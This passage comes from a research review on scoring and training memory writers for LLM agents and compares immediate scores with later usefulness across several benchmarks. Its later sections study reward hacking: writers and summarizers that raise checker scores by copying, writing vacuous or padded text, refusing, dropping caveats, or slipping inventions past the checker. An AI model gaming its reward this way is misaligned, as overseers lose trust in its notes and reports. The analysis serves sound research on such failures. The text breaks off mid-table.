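Defenders of immediate scores can use the Note C example as it stands. Better attribution reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because questions written from the source can only ask about things someone expected to find there, and nobody would think to ask whether the user had authorised bookings. Fei and colleagues' trap questions wouldn't help much, since there is only about one for every seven chunks and they target small talk. Final accuracy can also stay high when an agent bypasses its memory, as *DyadMem* (2026) found.

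The other objection is that training needs the later tasks in advance, but the actual later sessions don't exist yet when a developer trains the writer. These systems instead measure later use by success on questions that a person or model wrote beforehand. Mem-α's dataset has 4,139 histories with questions attached, and Fei and colleagues generated over 160,000 questions about single chunks and about 61,000 that span several. Writing such questions involves the same sort of guess about what is important as choosing the weights for a coverage score.

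Supporters of scoring by later use can answer that a guess about what will be useful transfers to new settings. MemBuilder trained on one collection of conversations and also beat its baselines on two others, and the writer that Fei and colleagues trained did best on a memory framework it had never used. Both results come from tests of answering questions about conversations, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that has to book a van or repair software, where what counts as useful may be quite different.

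### Can a writer know what will matter?

The two sides disagree about how much a writer can tell from the source. *MemSIF* (2026) compared a raw record with versions that kept the details rated most important at the time of writing. A reader could recover 82.19% of the details for later questions from the raw record, but only between 43.84% and 50.68% from the selective versions. The later-use camp sees this as a reason to learn importance from later sessions instead of trusting a model's first impression. But training can't enable a writer to recognise a fact whose importance depends on something that hasn't happened. Shi and colleagues accept this even within a single document, and let their agent search its old memories because they think a better update rule can't solve the problem alone.

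A third option is to keep the whole record and choose from it when the question arrives. *MIGRO* (2026) supports this with a short proof that if a writer gives two different histories the same memory, and some later question has a different answer in each, no reader can be sure of answering correctly in both. *Mnemon* (2026) accordingly stores raw records, but notes that the selection for each reply must still fit a fixed budget. The choice of score for the writer matters much less when a developer can keep everything, but it matters again once conversations have to be deleted or the record becomes too large to search well.

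### Is credit from later sessions a cost?

Most researchers in this area treat credit from later sessions as valuable but hard to assign. *Memory as a Controlled Process* describes the lack of credit from later tasks as a limitation that its method doesn't fix. Yan and colleagues keep the reward from the final memory and add reruns from identical stores to compare writes fairly.

Even perfectly accurate credit would still reward entries for steering the model that reads them, which is a problem for anyone who wants the store to be an honest record. The systems in this section leave fairly little room for steering, since a fixed model answers questions with fixed correct answers, and a misleading note usually leads to a wrong answer. There is more room when the reward is for completing a task, such as the booking that Note C helps an agent finish. A deletion test would find that the false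 permission in Note C was necessary for the booking, and would credit the note for it.

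## How well immediate scores predict later usefulness

An immediate score is worth training on only if the notes that score higher also prove more useful later. Results from training are mixed. SumOne's reconstruction reward made its summaries more useful to a web-research agent, whereas *MaxIM*'s information rewards produced fuller but less useful memories than rewarding the final result did.

An immediate score used for training only has to rank candidate notes correctly, so its correlation with later success matters more than how close the two values are.

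Even a perfect score wouldn't correlate perfectly with what happens next, since later sessions succeed or fail for many other reasons. Suppose that the chance of success in a later session depends on the note, and that across candidate notes this chance averages 0.5 with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1. If a score measured that chance exactly, its correlation with the success rate over $k$ later sessions would be

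$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 0.24/k}}$$

where 0.24 is the variance that luck adds to the result of a single session. The correlation is 0.2 for one session and 0.71 for the average of 25. A modest correlation can therefore mean that the score is poor, or only that the researchers measured later success on too few tasks.

### What the store holds and what the agent can answer

*Beyond Downstream QA* (Toma, de Kernier and colleagues, 2026) compares the contents of a store directly with the answers an agent gave from it. Its benchmark, FEB-30, has 30 sequences of documents about facts that change. The researchers fixed the facts first, then had language models write emails, meeting notes and reports containing them, so they knew what the store should hold after each document. In one sequence, a customer runs a three-terabyte database on its own premises, considers two cloud replacements,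 chooses one and starts copying its data. Each document contains only new information, so the system has to keep track of earlier facts itself.

The sequences cover six kinds of difficulty, such as facts that are hard to retrieve and authors who disagree. After each document, the researchers measure coverage, which here is the share of the claims expected at that point that some entry in the store entails. The store score for a sequence $T$, written $\text{Acc}(T)$, is the average coverage over all its documents. The answer score $\text{Extr}(T)$ comes from a question about the final state of the facts. The system retrieves entries, a model answers from them, and a judge gives 1, 0.5 or 0. For $N$ sequences, the mean gap and the share of large gaps are

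$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{T}|\text{Acc}(T) - \text{Extr}(T)| \qquad \text{DivRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{T}\mathbb{1}\big[|\text{Acc}(T) - \text{Extr}(T)| > 0.15\big]$$

Toma and colleagues ran one memory system 11 times on the whole benchmark. It extracts observations from each document, looks up related entries, and then creates, revises or reinforces an entry. The results, in per cent except for the gap, which is in points, were:

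| Kind of difficulty | Store score | Answer score | Mean gap | Sequences with a gap over 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that hide a bad store | 82.2 | 54.5 | 29.5 | 67.3 |
| Facts that are hard to retrieve | 60.3 | 50.9 | 13.5 | 45.5 |
| Choosing the right operation | 70.8 | 48.9 | 25.8 | 54.5 |
| Merging several observations | 52.8 | 49.2 | 10.4 | 21.2 |
| Facts that change over time | 59.3 | 47.3 | 14.4 | 45.5 |
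| Several authors | 41.5 | 41.8 | 10.6 | 34.5 |
| All 30 sequences | 60.6 | 48.8 | 16.8 | 43.6 |

On average, the store scored 11.8 points higher than the answers. It led by more than five points in 18 of the 30 sequences, the two were within five points in nine, and the answers did better in three. The top row of the table is the most surprising, because Toma and colleagues designed that category to show the opposite, with a strong model giving good answers from a store that was wrong or out of date. The answering model had instructions to use only the retrieved entries, so it had little room to make up for a bad store.

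Some of the gap probably arises because the store score averages over every stage of a sequence, while the question concerns only the last. If coverage falls from 100% to 75% to 50% as documents arrive, the store score is 75%, but an answer that perfectly reflects the final store gets 50%. This produces a 25-point gap without any failure of retrieval. Coverage did tend to fall, from about 65% after the first two documents to about 50% after the fifth.

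Both scores are also coarse. In 16 of the 30 sequences, the answer score was exactly 50% in all 11 runs, almost certainly because the judge gave half marks every time. All three sequences in which the answers scored higher than the store are among these 16, so they are weak evidence that the answering model compensated for a bad store. The store score includes half marks too, although they aren't in the published formula. One sequence has a store score of 37.5% even though Toma and colleagues count all of its claims as missing.

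The correlation between the store score and the answer score was 0.42 across all 330 pairs, and 0.55 when Toma and colleagues averaged the 11 runs of each sequence. This rise would be expected if part of the disagreement were noise. But these correlations compare different sequences, some much harder than others, whereas training compares several notes about the same source. The store score may not distinguish good notes from bad ones in that setting, even if it distinguishes easy sequences from hard ones.

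Comparing versions of the system comes closer to that. An improved version raised the store score from 57.6% to 61.1% on the same documents, while the answer score went from 48.8% to 48.5%. The extra facts may never have reached the answering model, or the judge's three-mark scale may have been too coarse to show the improvement. Either way, four configurations of one design can't show how other memory systems would behave.

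FEB-30 also measures another possible immediate score, the share of updates for which the system chose the right operation. This share was 20.1% overall. It was lower for facts that change over time (0.4%) than for documents by several authors (28.8%), yet the store covered more of the claims for the changing facts (59.3% versus 41.5%). Rewarding a writer for choosing the expected operation could therefore raise its score without improving what it stores.

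### Seven memory systems in two orders

The HaluMem benchmark measures what a system extracts from conversations and how well it answers questions afterwards. Yang and colleagues report both for seven systems, and only updating and answers for an eighth, Zep. All figures are percentages:

| System | Extraction accuracy | Extraction recall | Extraction F1 | Updates correct | Answers correct | Answers false |
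|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMem | 67.81 | 56.73 | 69.45 | 46.84 | 55.22 | 6.07 |
| Mem0 | 60.86 | 42.91 | 57.31 | 25.50 | 53.02 | 19.17 |
| Supermemory | 60.83 | 41.53 | 56.90 | 16.37 | 54.07 | 22.24 |
| Mem-T | 67.13 | 36.60 | 52.69 | 45.53 | 59.43 | 26.11 |
| Memobase | 32.29 | 14.55 | 25.13 | 5.20 | 35.33 | 29.97 |
| MemAgent | 82.02 | 12.39 | 22.03 | 11.66 | 42.11 | 28.70 |
| AtomMem | 87.50 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 2.14 | 31.27 | 5.56 |
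| Zep | – | – | – | 47.28 | 55.47 | 21.92 |

Ranked by extraction F1, the seven systems are in the order TrustMem, Mem0, Supermemory, Mem-T, Memobase, MemAgent and AtomMem. Ranked by correct answers, the order is Mem-T, TrustMem, Supermemory, Mem0, MemAgent, Memobase and AtomMem. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.71, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed. Recall alone gives the same correlation because it ranks the systems exactly as F1 does. With only seven systems, unrelated rankings would agree or disagree this strongly nearly one time in ten.

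Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the four systems that store a fair amount and the three that store little. Among those four, F1 barely predicts correct answers, since Mem-T has the lowest F1 but the most correct answers.

Extraction accuracy, the closest of these measures to faithfulness, is a much worse predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.18. AtomMem has the highest accuracy because it hardly extracts anything. Its recall corresponds to about 40 of the benchmark's roughly 15,000 reference memories, and it answers the fewest questions correctly of the seven systems, at 31.27%. Perhaps it gets that many right because a model can guess some answers or earn credit for admitting that it doesn't know. If so, only the part of each system's score above about 31% reflects what its memory contributes.

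Accurate entries don't prevent false answers either. MemAgent's entries are 82.02% accurate, but 28.70% of its answers are false, compared with 19.17% for Mem0, whose entries are less accurate. True entries help only with the questions they cover, and for the rest the answering model either guesses or declines to answer. AtomMem's model mostly declined, leaving 64% of questions unanswered.

The update score, which measures how often a system correctly revises its memory when facts change, tracks correct answers most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the same seven systems. This makes sense, since a system can revise a fact properly only if it stored the fact and can find it again. But this score was picked as the best of several after the results were known, so the correlation still needs to be confirmed.

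Besides writing memories differently, the systems each have their own store format and search method, and some are commercial products while others are research models trained for the purpose. The shares of correct, false and omitted answers add up to between 98.9% and 100.8% for the other systems, but to only 73.75% for TrustMem. If the judge never classified the missing quarter of TrustMem's answers, about 75% of those it did classify would be correct, well ahead of Mem-T. Extraction F1 would then look like a better predictor than it does in the table.

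The ranking of memory systems also depends on which later tasks researchers choose. On MemoryAgentBench, which tests finding facts, learning from examples and summarising long texts, Yang and colleagues report average scores of 65.7 for TrustMem, 53.1 for MemAgent, 49.5 for Mem-T and 13.2 for AtomMem. Mem-T scores 3.6 points below MemAgent on this benchmark but 17 points above it on HaluMem's questions. A single immediate score can't predict both rankings unless it depends on the task.

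### Models that predict usefulness

Another approach is to train a model to predict whether a change to memory will do harm. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MEMGYM* for coding agents, whose history has to be compressed when it grows too long. The slow way to test a compression is to let the agent continue working in an isolated copy of the software and check whether it still fixes the bug. They estimate that one such episode costs $2.10, and that comparing five compression methods on several kinds of task, with three repeats, costs about $6,300.

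The reward model MemRM has 1.7 billion parameters and runs in less than a second. It takes as input the context before compression, the compressed version and the agent's proposed next action, and estimates the probability that the compression leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. This is slightly more than an immediate score, because it uses one action from after the write, but it does not require a later session.

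To train it, Xu and colleagues took 846 compression points from recorded runs and damaged the compressed versions in six ways. They blanked out half the text, dropped a fifth of the sentences, deleted file paths, removed names and values needed later, inserted false facts, or cut the last ten messages. The labels drew on three sources:

1. whether the agent solved the task in the original run
2. whether a damaged version changed the agent's next action when they replayed the run
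3. another model's opinion of what the compression had lost

This gave 18,637 examples, of which 87.8% had the label "harmful".

MemRM had an AUROC of 0.985 on software projects it had not seen in training. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random safe compression above a random harmful one, so 0.5 is chance. Its accuracy was 97.2%, although always answering "harmful" would be right for about 88% of examples in the full dataset.

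The result didn't carry over to new conditions. On compression methods not used in training, and on web browsing tasks, the AUROC was about 0.43, slightly worse than chance. Xu and colleagues also report 0.71 and 0.75 for selected subsets containing about a quarter and a fifth of the events. They chose those subsets partly by requiring an AUROC above 0.5 in each group, so the figures don't show how well the model would do on another new kind of event. In one group of browsing runs, the model's predictions were systematically backwards. The model probably failed under new conditions because it had learned to recognise the six kinds of artificial damage, which look different from the errors caused by real compression.

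Success on whole tasks suggests why such predictions are hard to transfer. Xu and colleagues compared agents with and without compression of their history:

| Task | Model | Without compression (%) | With compression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software faults | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Fixing software faults | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| Fixing software faults | GPT-OSS-120B | 22.3 | 19.1 |
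| Customer-service conversations | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| Web tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.3 | 35.0 |

A summary always loses part of its source. This does little harm to a coding agent, which can reopen a file, but it matters more in a conversation, where a customer's earlier request exists nowhere else. The effect of an omission therefore depends on whether the agent can get the information back, and comparing the source with the memory cannot show that. The gain on conversations is uncertain because two runs without compression differed by nearly as much. In one of them, from a separate comparison, the same model solved 57.6% of the same 288 tasks.

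Many immediate scores come from a general language model with no special training as a judge. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,400 pairs of memory histories. The judge sees the source, along with the series of memory updates and the final result for each history, and chooses the better history. In some pairs, only one history led to a correct answer. In others, both did, but the researchers had damaged one of the memories along the way. A random choice would be right half the time.

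The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly in 74.75% of pairs, and the weakest in 38.17%. (Scores can fall below 50% because an answer in the wrong format counts as a mistake.) Accuracy varied greatly with the kind of flaw:

| What was wrong with the worse memory | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) | Best of the 13 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Important source material withheld from the writer | 91.05 | 91.79 |
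| Irrelevant material added | 47.84 | 54.90 |
| Skipped updates in Mem0, wrong final answer | 64.07 | 64.07 |
| Skipped updates in Mem0, right final answer | 45.91 | 45.91 |
| Skipped updates in A-Mem, wrong final answer | 70.61 | 71.43 |
| Skipped updates in A-Mem, right final answer | 84.28 | 84.28 |

The rows with a wrong final answer are the closest to a test of later usefulness, because in those rows the better memory is the one that led to success. The best judges identified that memory 64% to 71% of the time, even though they could also see the final answers. A verifier that scores a note when it is written can't see a final answer, so its task is probably harder.

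Judges were much better at noticing missing information than clutter. A writer trained on such a judge's preferences would be penalized for omissions but hardly at all for padding, which is one reason to penalize length separately, as SumOne does. Tang and colleagues also found that when both final answers were right, judges tended to prefer whichever memory came earlier in the prompt. When only one answer was right, swapping the order did not change their choices.

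The difference between Mem0 and A-Mem may come from the short topic label that A-Mem attaches to each memory, since Tang and colleagues found that judges did better with such labels than without them. The judges in this test date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But all 13 models, including the strongest, were weak on clutter, so general improvements alone may not fix that weakness.

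### Training one memory on different objectives

Even a good predictor may be a bad target for training, as Liu and colleagues found when they rewarded an agent's certainty about its final answer. *KEEPER* offers a more direct comparison, because it keeps the memory system the same and changes only the training objective. The agent works through a task one subtask at a time and rewrites a short text memory after each action. A model of three billion parameters learns both jobs by imitating recorded runs, with one of four extra objectives:

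- **Reward prediction:** predict a label for the action just taken, which is 1 if the action finished the subtask, −1 if it was invalid and 0 otherwise.
- **Next-context prediction:** predict the meaning of the next observation and the next memory.
- **Reference matching:** produce an internal representation close in meaning to the reference memory in the recorded run.
- **Update stability:** change the representation only a little when the previous memory is altered, for example by deleting a sentence or swapping an object's name.

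Reward prediction is the most task-specific of these, because its label depends on progress in the task. It can still be scored immediately, since the label concerns an action the agent has already taken. Reference matching is the closest to an ordinary coverage score, because it compares the memory with a text that someone has judged correct.

The researchers tested the agents on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments scored for partial progress, and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks scored by the percentage completed. They also tested every agent again after offline reinforcement learning, which continues training from recorded runs without any of the extra objectives. Each cell gives the score on familiar tasks and then on unseen ones:

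| Extra objective | ScienceWorld, before | ScienceWorld, after | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.39 / 45.23 | 45.46 / 42.11 | 93.57 / 92.54 | 94.29 / 92.54 |
| Reward prediction | 49.39 / 49.01 | 52.43 / 50.48 | 96.43 / 95.52 | 95.71 / 94.78 |
| Next-context prediction | 45.96 / 44.46 | 47.81 / 46.31 | 92.86 / 91.79 | 93.57 / 92.54 |
| Reference matching | 41.85 / 40.90 | 46.82 / 44.62 | 92.14 / 90.30 | 92.86 / 91.04 |
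| Update stability | 49.12 / 48.63 | 49.52 / 49.02 | 95.71 / 94.78 | 95.00 / 94.03 |
| All four | 48.32 / 47.73 | 50.28 / 49.65 | 92.86 / 91.79 | 93.57 / 93.28 |

Reward prediction came first in all eight comparisons. It also came first on both halves of ALFWorld in a repeat of the test on a different two-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. Reference matching came last in every comparison made before reinforcement learning, including those on the second model.

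Reward prediction probably helps because, to predict whether an action has finished the subtask, the model has to represent what is already done, and the agent needs the same information to choose its next action. Two memories can be nearly identical in meaning except for whether the pot is already on the stove. This difference barely affects reference matching but determines what the agent should do next.

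Another weakness of reference matching is that it trains a representation the model produces after reading the reference memory. The model can therefore improve its score by representing that text better, without getting better at writing good memories.

The four objectives together did worse than reward prediction alone, apparently because they all update the same parameters and two of them, next-context prediction and reference matching, had lowered the scores on their own. Reward prediction also had a weight of 0.5 in the combined training, while each of the others had a weight of 1, though the weights are only a rough guide to influence because the losses have different scales. The researchers didn't try combining just the two objectives that had helped.

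These results are weaker than the consistent ranking makes them look. The published settings list a single random seed, and the ALFWorld gaps are tiny. Before reinforcement learning, reward prediction beat no extra objective by four episodes out of 140 on familiar tasks and four out of 134 on unseen ones. It beat update stability by one episode on each. Reward prediction's lead on ScienceWorld after reinforcement learning is larger, at 7 to 8 points over no extra objective, but part of that lead exists because the agent with no extra objective got worse.

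The memory writer and the part of the agent that chooses actions share parameters, so training the model to recognise a finished subtask may have improved its choice of actions directly, with little change in what it wrote down. The researchers tracked false claims through only one run, by an agent trained without extra objectives, so they can't say which objective produced the more accurate memories.

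Update stability came second, but it nearly matched reward prediction in most of the comparisons made before reinforcement learning, and it needs no reward label or information from later in the run. So one task-agnostic objective did help this agent, although it rewards a memory for changing little rather than for what it records.

### The closest predictors and the missing experiment

The scores that best predict usefulness tend to include some information about how the system will use the memory. On Enwik8, a compressor trained to preserve what attention reads did slightly better than one trained to preserve everything. Belief entropy, which requires knowing the task, tracked accuracy fairly well. In KEEPER, a label about progress did better than a comparison with a reference text. Coverage, which uses no such information, can distinguish a nearly empty store from a reasonably full one,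 but there is little evidence that it can rank two good ones. COSMIC's mutual information did predict classifier results moderately well, but those tasks require little from a memory.

Faithfulness has hardly been fairly tested as a predictor of later usefulness. HaluMem's accuracy column mixes it with how little a system writes, and TrustMem's ablation doesn't separate it from coverage. A single false entry may be harmless in hundreds of sessions but damaging in one, so a correlation with average success would understate how much faithfulness matters.

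None of these studies compares alternative notes about the same session by what happens when an agent relies on each. An experiment that did so would go roughly like this:

1. Choose a set of sessions, and fix the starting store, the retriever and the model that reads the store.
2. Have the writer produce 20 candidate notes for each session.
3. Score every note for reconstruction, coverage and faithfulness before anyone chooses the later tasks.
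4. Run the same 25 later sessions from each note, including some in which the agent acts and doesn't only answer questions.
5. Rank the 20 notes for each session by each score and by later success, and measure how well the orders agree.
6. Train separate writers from the same starting model, each on one immediate score alone, and another on later success, with equal computation and several seeds. Test them on new kinds of task.

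Step 5 would show which scores predict later usefulness, and step 6 would show whether they still do when a writer is trying to raise them. KEEPER's comparison resembles step 6, but its objectives train an internal representation instead of scoring the written note.

With 100 sessions, step 4 would take 50,000 runs. That would cost about $20,000 at the $0.40 Xu and colleagues give for a customer-service conversation, or about $105,000 at their cost for a coding episode. Cheaper models or fewer candidates per session would lower the total. Running fewer later sessions would also save money but wouldn't be worth it, because with only one per note, even a perfect score would have a correlation of about 0.2 with the result.

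## Weak memories that still earn a high immediate score

A score that ranks ordinary notes well may stop doing so once a model is trained to raise it. Training favours whatever raises the score most easily, even if the notes don't get better, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*. Most experiments on it concern summaries and long answers, but these tasks closely resemble memory writing because in each a model condenses a source and a checker compares the result with that source.

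### Copying the whole source

A transcript of the house-move session lets a reader rebuild the whole session and answer any question about it, and contains nothing that the session doesn't support. It therefore gets full marks for reconstruction, coverage and faithfulness. A four-line note scores better only when developers deduct points for length or set a length limit.

Yang and colleagues use a price. Their reward for a short store is

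$$R_{\text{eff}} = 1 - \frac{|M_T|}{\sum_t |c_t|}$$

where $|M_T|$ is the length of the finished store and the sum is the length of all the text that the writer read. At its weight of 0.05, doubling a store from 10% to 20% of the text costs the writer only 0.005. Even this small price improved their test scores, probably because a shorter store is easier to search.

A penalty per word also affects which facts survive. Suppose that the score rises by 0.1 for each of the ten facts in the house-move session that the memory covers, and falls by 0.02 for each word. An entry is then worth writing only if it has fewer than five words. "Piano goes into storage" gains 0.1 and loses 0.08, so the writer keeps it. "Cat needs medicine twice a day" loses 0.12, so the writer drops it, although the cat's medicine matters more. Shortening that entry to "Cat medicine twice daily" saves it and improves it.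 But "Cat twice daily" has an even smaller penalty, and a checker that can see the conversation may accept it, even though the agent that reads the entry a month later won't have the conversation.

A hard limit avoids having to decide how heavily to penalize length, but a limit that is too tight lowers accuracy. Jeong and colleagues trained their paper-reading agent under several memory limits. Its accuracy score was 34.26 with 100 tokens of memory and 66.39 with 500, after which it levelled off at about 67. The untrained agent scored 31.30 with 500 tokens and 64.32 with 2,000, so quadrupling the space improved accuracy almost as much as training did.

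A length limit doesn't stop a writer from filling the space with detail. Training on information rewards alone produced the fullest memories, but GPT-4.1 judged them more useful than the untrained agent's only 47.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for memories from training on the final result. Model judges may not correct this during training, since those Tang and colleagues tested were poor at noticing clutter.

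### Saying as little as possible

A pure faithfulness score has the opposite problem, because it rewards a writer for leaving claims out. Suppose a note contains several claims, and claim $i$ has probability $q_i$ of passing the check. If the score is the share of claims that pass, its expected value is the average of the $q_i$, and the writer can maximise it by keeping only the claim most likely to pass. If the checker judges the whole note at once, every additional claim lowers the chance of passing. Four independent claims that each pass 95% of the time all pass together only 81% of the time. AtomMem is an example of the result, since it had the most accurate entries in the HaluMem comparison but stored almost nothing.

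The usual remedy is to reward coverage as well, but the score then depends on how the two are combined. SumOne adds recall and precision, so for one hidden block of text, a recall of 0.1 with a precision of 1 scores 1.1, the same as a recall of 0.5 with a precision of 0.6. A writer can therefore make up for missing facts by being cautious. The harmonic mean, which HaluMem uses for its F1 score, penalises whichever of the two is lower and gives 0.18 and 0.55 for the same examples.

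A minimum length is a poor substitute for coverage. "The user discussed moving house" is true, takes up space and is nearly useless.

### What entailment rewards do to summaries

Copying also makes a text more faithful without making the writer any better at paraphrasing. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the progress in faithful summarization came from copying. They sorted training examples by how many of the summary's words occurred in the source, then trained one model on each quarter of the data, with no special training in faithfulness. On a set of news headlines, the model trained on the quarter with the least copying took 50% of its words from the source, and human annotators found 72% of its summaries faithful. The model trained on the quarter with the most copying took 87% of its words from the source, and annotators found 89%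 of its summaries faithful.

These four models give the faithfulness to expect from a system at a given level of copying. One published method, which drops the training examples that are hardest for a model, reached 87.2% faithfulness with 79.6% of its words from the source. A straight line between the two nearest control models gives about 87.8% at that level of copying, so the method was no more faithful than its copying would predict. To reduce copying, Ladhak and colleagues generated four candidates and, from those a checker considered faithful, picked the one that copied least. This cut the share of copied words from 76% in their baseline to 65%, with about the same faithfulness (84.2% against 83.3%).

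Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a summarizer directly on a checker's score. The reward was the log-probability, according to an entailment model, that a news article supported the whole one-sentence summary. A second term, the *anchor*, penalised the summarizer for moving away from the model it started as. They tried a weak and a strong anchor, with different sampling settings for each. Human raters judged summaries of 100 articles, and all figures except the length are percentages:

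| Measure | Before | Weak anchor | Strong anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that the entailment model accepts | 63.9 | 94.7 | 83.2 |
| Fully supported, according to human raters | 27.3 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Covers what matters, according to human raters | 61.6 | 78.0 | 70.6 |
| Concise, according to human raters | 35.0 | 61.0 | 45.3 |
| Summary words that occur in the article | 68.9 | 75.0 | 72.1 |
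| Length in words and punctuation marks | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

These results count in favour of immediate scores. The summaries became shorter and closer to the article's vocabulary, but human readers also found them better on every quality in the table. With the strong anchor, the length barely changed, but more than half of the gain in support was lost. Model size also mattered, since these results come from a model of 11 billion parameters, while one of 220 million learned to write summaries half as long as the reference summaries, even with the strong anchor.

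A one-sentence summary leaves little room for copying. Longer texts leave more, and there the same kind of reward does worse. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. If the model copies a share $\rho$ of its sentences, and the passages support a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of those it writes itself, the reward is

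$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one collection of answers, human annotators judged 1.9% of the copied sentences and 12.2% of the others to be unsupported. At those rates, raising the share of copied sentences, $\rho$, from 0.4 to 0.7 adds about three points to the reward, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues found that training exploits this gap. The table shows a 9-billion-parameter model before and after training, with and without two common defences. A sentence counts as *vacuous* if the checker accepts it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text.

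| Training | Reward | Copied words (%) | Length in words | Vacuous sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Expected answers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Reward and an anchor | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Reward and a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

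Each defence blocked one easy way to score well, but the model learned another. With the reward alone, it wrote a line or two, mostly copied. The anchor stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. With the penalty for copying, the model learned to decline most questions.

As a remedy, Pham and colleagues propose crediting a sentence only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, the question alone doesn't establish it, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the other sentences from the group of attempts, so a copied sentence gets no credit for being in a good answer. Averaged over five collections of questions, the same model's copying fell from 28.1% to 22.2%, its vacuous sentences fell from 27.9% to 13.3%, and its answers grew from 97 to 109 words. A separate judge found fewer errors in the sentences the model wrote itself (2.9% against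 4.7%). In a check on another model, human annotators found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, against 33.2% before training. One drawback is that the trained models refuse less often when the passages don't contain the answer.

Copying is less of a fault in a memory than in an answer, because a user's exact words are sometimes the best record. But a copied sentence may not make sense by itself. "Let's do it on the 3rd" is a faithful entry, and a verifier that reads it beside the conversation will pass it, but a later agent can't tell what was to happen on the 3rd. A developer could catch such entries by showing them to a model without the source and asking what they refer to. The test for vacuous sentences can also be adapted to memories by giving the checker a one-line description of the session instead of the question. The writer would then get no credit for an entry that the description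 already implies.

### True notes that mislead

A note can contain nothing but supported claims and still lead its reader to the wrong decision. Suppose that the user returns to discuss a removal firm, and that the session contains six facts:

1. The firm's quote is the cheapest of three.
2. It is free on 3 March.
3. A friend recommends it.
4. Last year it broke a neighbour's wardrobe and refused to pay.
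5. The user won't book before seeing its insurance certificate.
6. The certificate hasn't arrived.

The store has room for three more entries. Note D holds facts 1, 2 and 3, and Note E holds facts 4, 5 and 6. In the next session the user says, "Please sort out the removal." An agent that reads Note D will probably book the firm, and one that reads Note E will ask about the certificate first. Both notes score 3/3 for faithfulness and 3/6 for coverage.

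A length penalty can produce Note D even if the writer doesn't intend it, because conditions and exceptions take up words. Roit and colleagues saw something similar when they examined 60 cases in which a summary's status changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the summary had lost a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. One summary reported that the police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, and a later version left out the suspicion. Dropping a doubtful detail is often right, but the reward is the same when the reader needs that detail.

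Rewarding memories for their usefulness can also distort their emphasis. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes summaries of users that draw on several kinds of record. When the reward was the probability that a model gave to the correct prediction about the user, the summaries focused on the user's activities and included little from the other records. The most decisive details raised that probability most, so subtler ones were left out. Neither study measured whether readers made worse decisions as a result, so the evidence that training produces misleading notes is indirect.

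Counting facts gives Note D and Note E the same score, but some other coverage checks would separate them. Weighting the facts by importance helps if the model that sets the weights identifies fact 5 as a condition on everything else. A more reliable check searches the source for anything that limits or qualifies each claim in the note. It would find facts 4, 5 and 6 for Note D, and the cheap quote for Note E. This check doesn't require guessing what later requests will be, but it takes at least one more model call per claim, and someone still has to decide which qualifications are serious enough to count.

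Another check gives one model the session and another only the note, then compares their decisions on a question such as "May the agent book this firm now?" The answers differ for Note D and agree for Note E. This is a small-scale version of COSMIC's adviser and politician. Of these checks, only this one can catch a note that contains all six facts but mentions the certificate as an afterthought, provided that the test reader is as likely to overlook it as the later agent. Its weakness is that somebody has to think of the question.

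### Errors that the checker accepts

Training a writer on a checker's score removes the errors the checker detects. Suppose a writer's notes contain 100 invented claims and the checker catches 75. Training teaches the writer to stop making claims like those 75 but doesn't discourage claims like the other 25. The same checker then catches almost none of the inventions that remain, so its accuracy on a standard benchmark overstates how well it will do on the writer it has trained.

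Roit and colleagues found errors of this kind. After training, their entailment model accepted 94.7% of the summaries, while human raters accepted 56.6%. Part of the gap arose because the raters had to reject a summary for any slight deviation. Both rates had risen by about 30 points, so training did improve the text. But a majority of raters rejected 39 summaries, most of which the entailment model had accepted, and 28 of the 39 contained a small invention such as a name, a number or a role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a post that the article never mentioned. Roit and colleagues suspect that the entailment model was relying on its own general knowledge. A memory checker could make the same mistake by accepting a note that the user is a nurse when she said only that she works night shifts.

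The score can rise while the text gets no better. Pham and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding support, across four models and five collections of questions. The average reward rose from 83.5 to between 90.2 and 92.7. Two language models that had no part in the training then compared whole answers. Neither preferred the answers from any of the three methods, which won between 31% and 50% of comparisons with the untrained models' answers. Their own method reached a reward of 90.6 and did as well as the untrained models in these comparisons, so a reward of about 90 could accompany answers that were as good as before or clearly worse.

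Jeong and colleagues had a similar result with memory itself. Their agent kept a record of a simulated user's goals, preferences and mood, and a language model rated the final record against the user's true state on a scale of 1 to 10. Three training methods ended with nearly equal ratings. Jeong and colleagues then had an assistant use each record, and compared it with an assistant that had no record at all:

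| Training method | Rating of the final record | Claims that contradict the conversation (%) | Change in user satisfaction |
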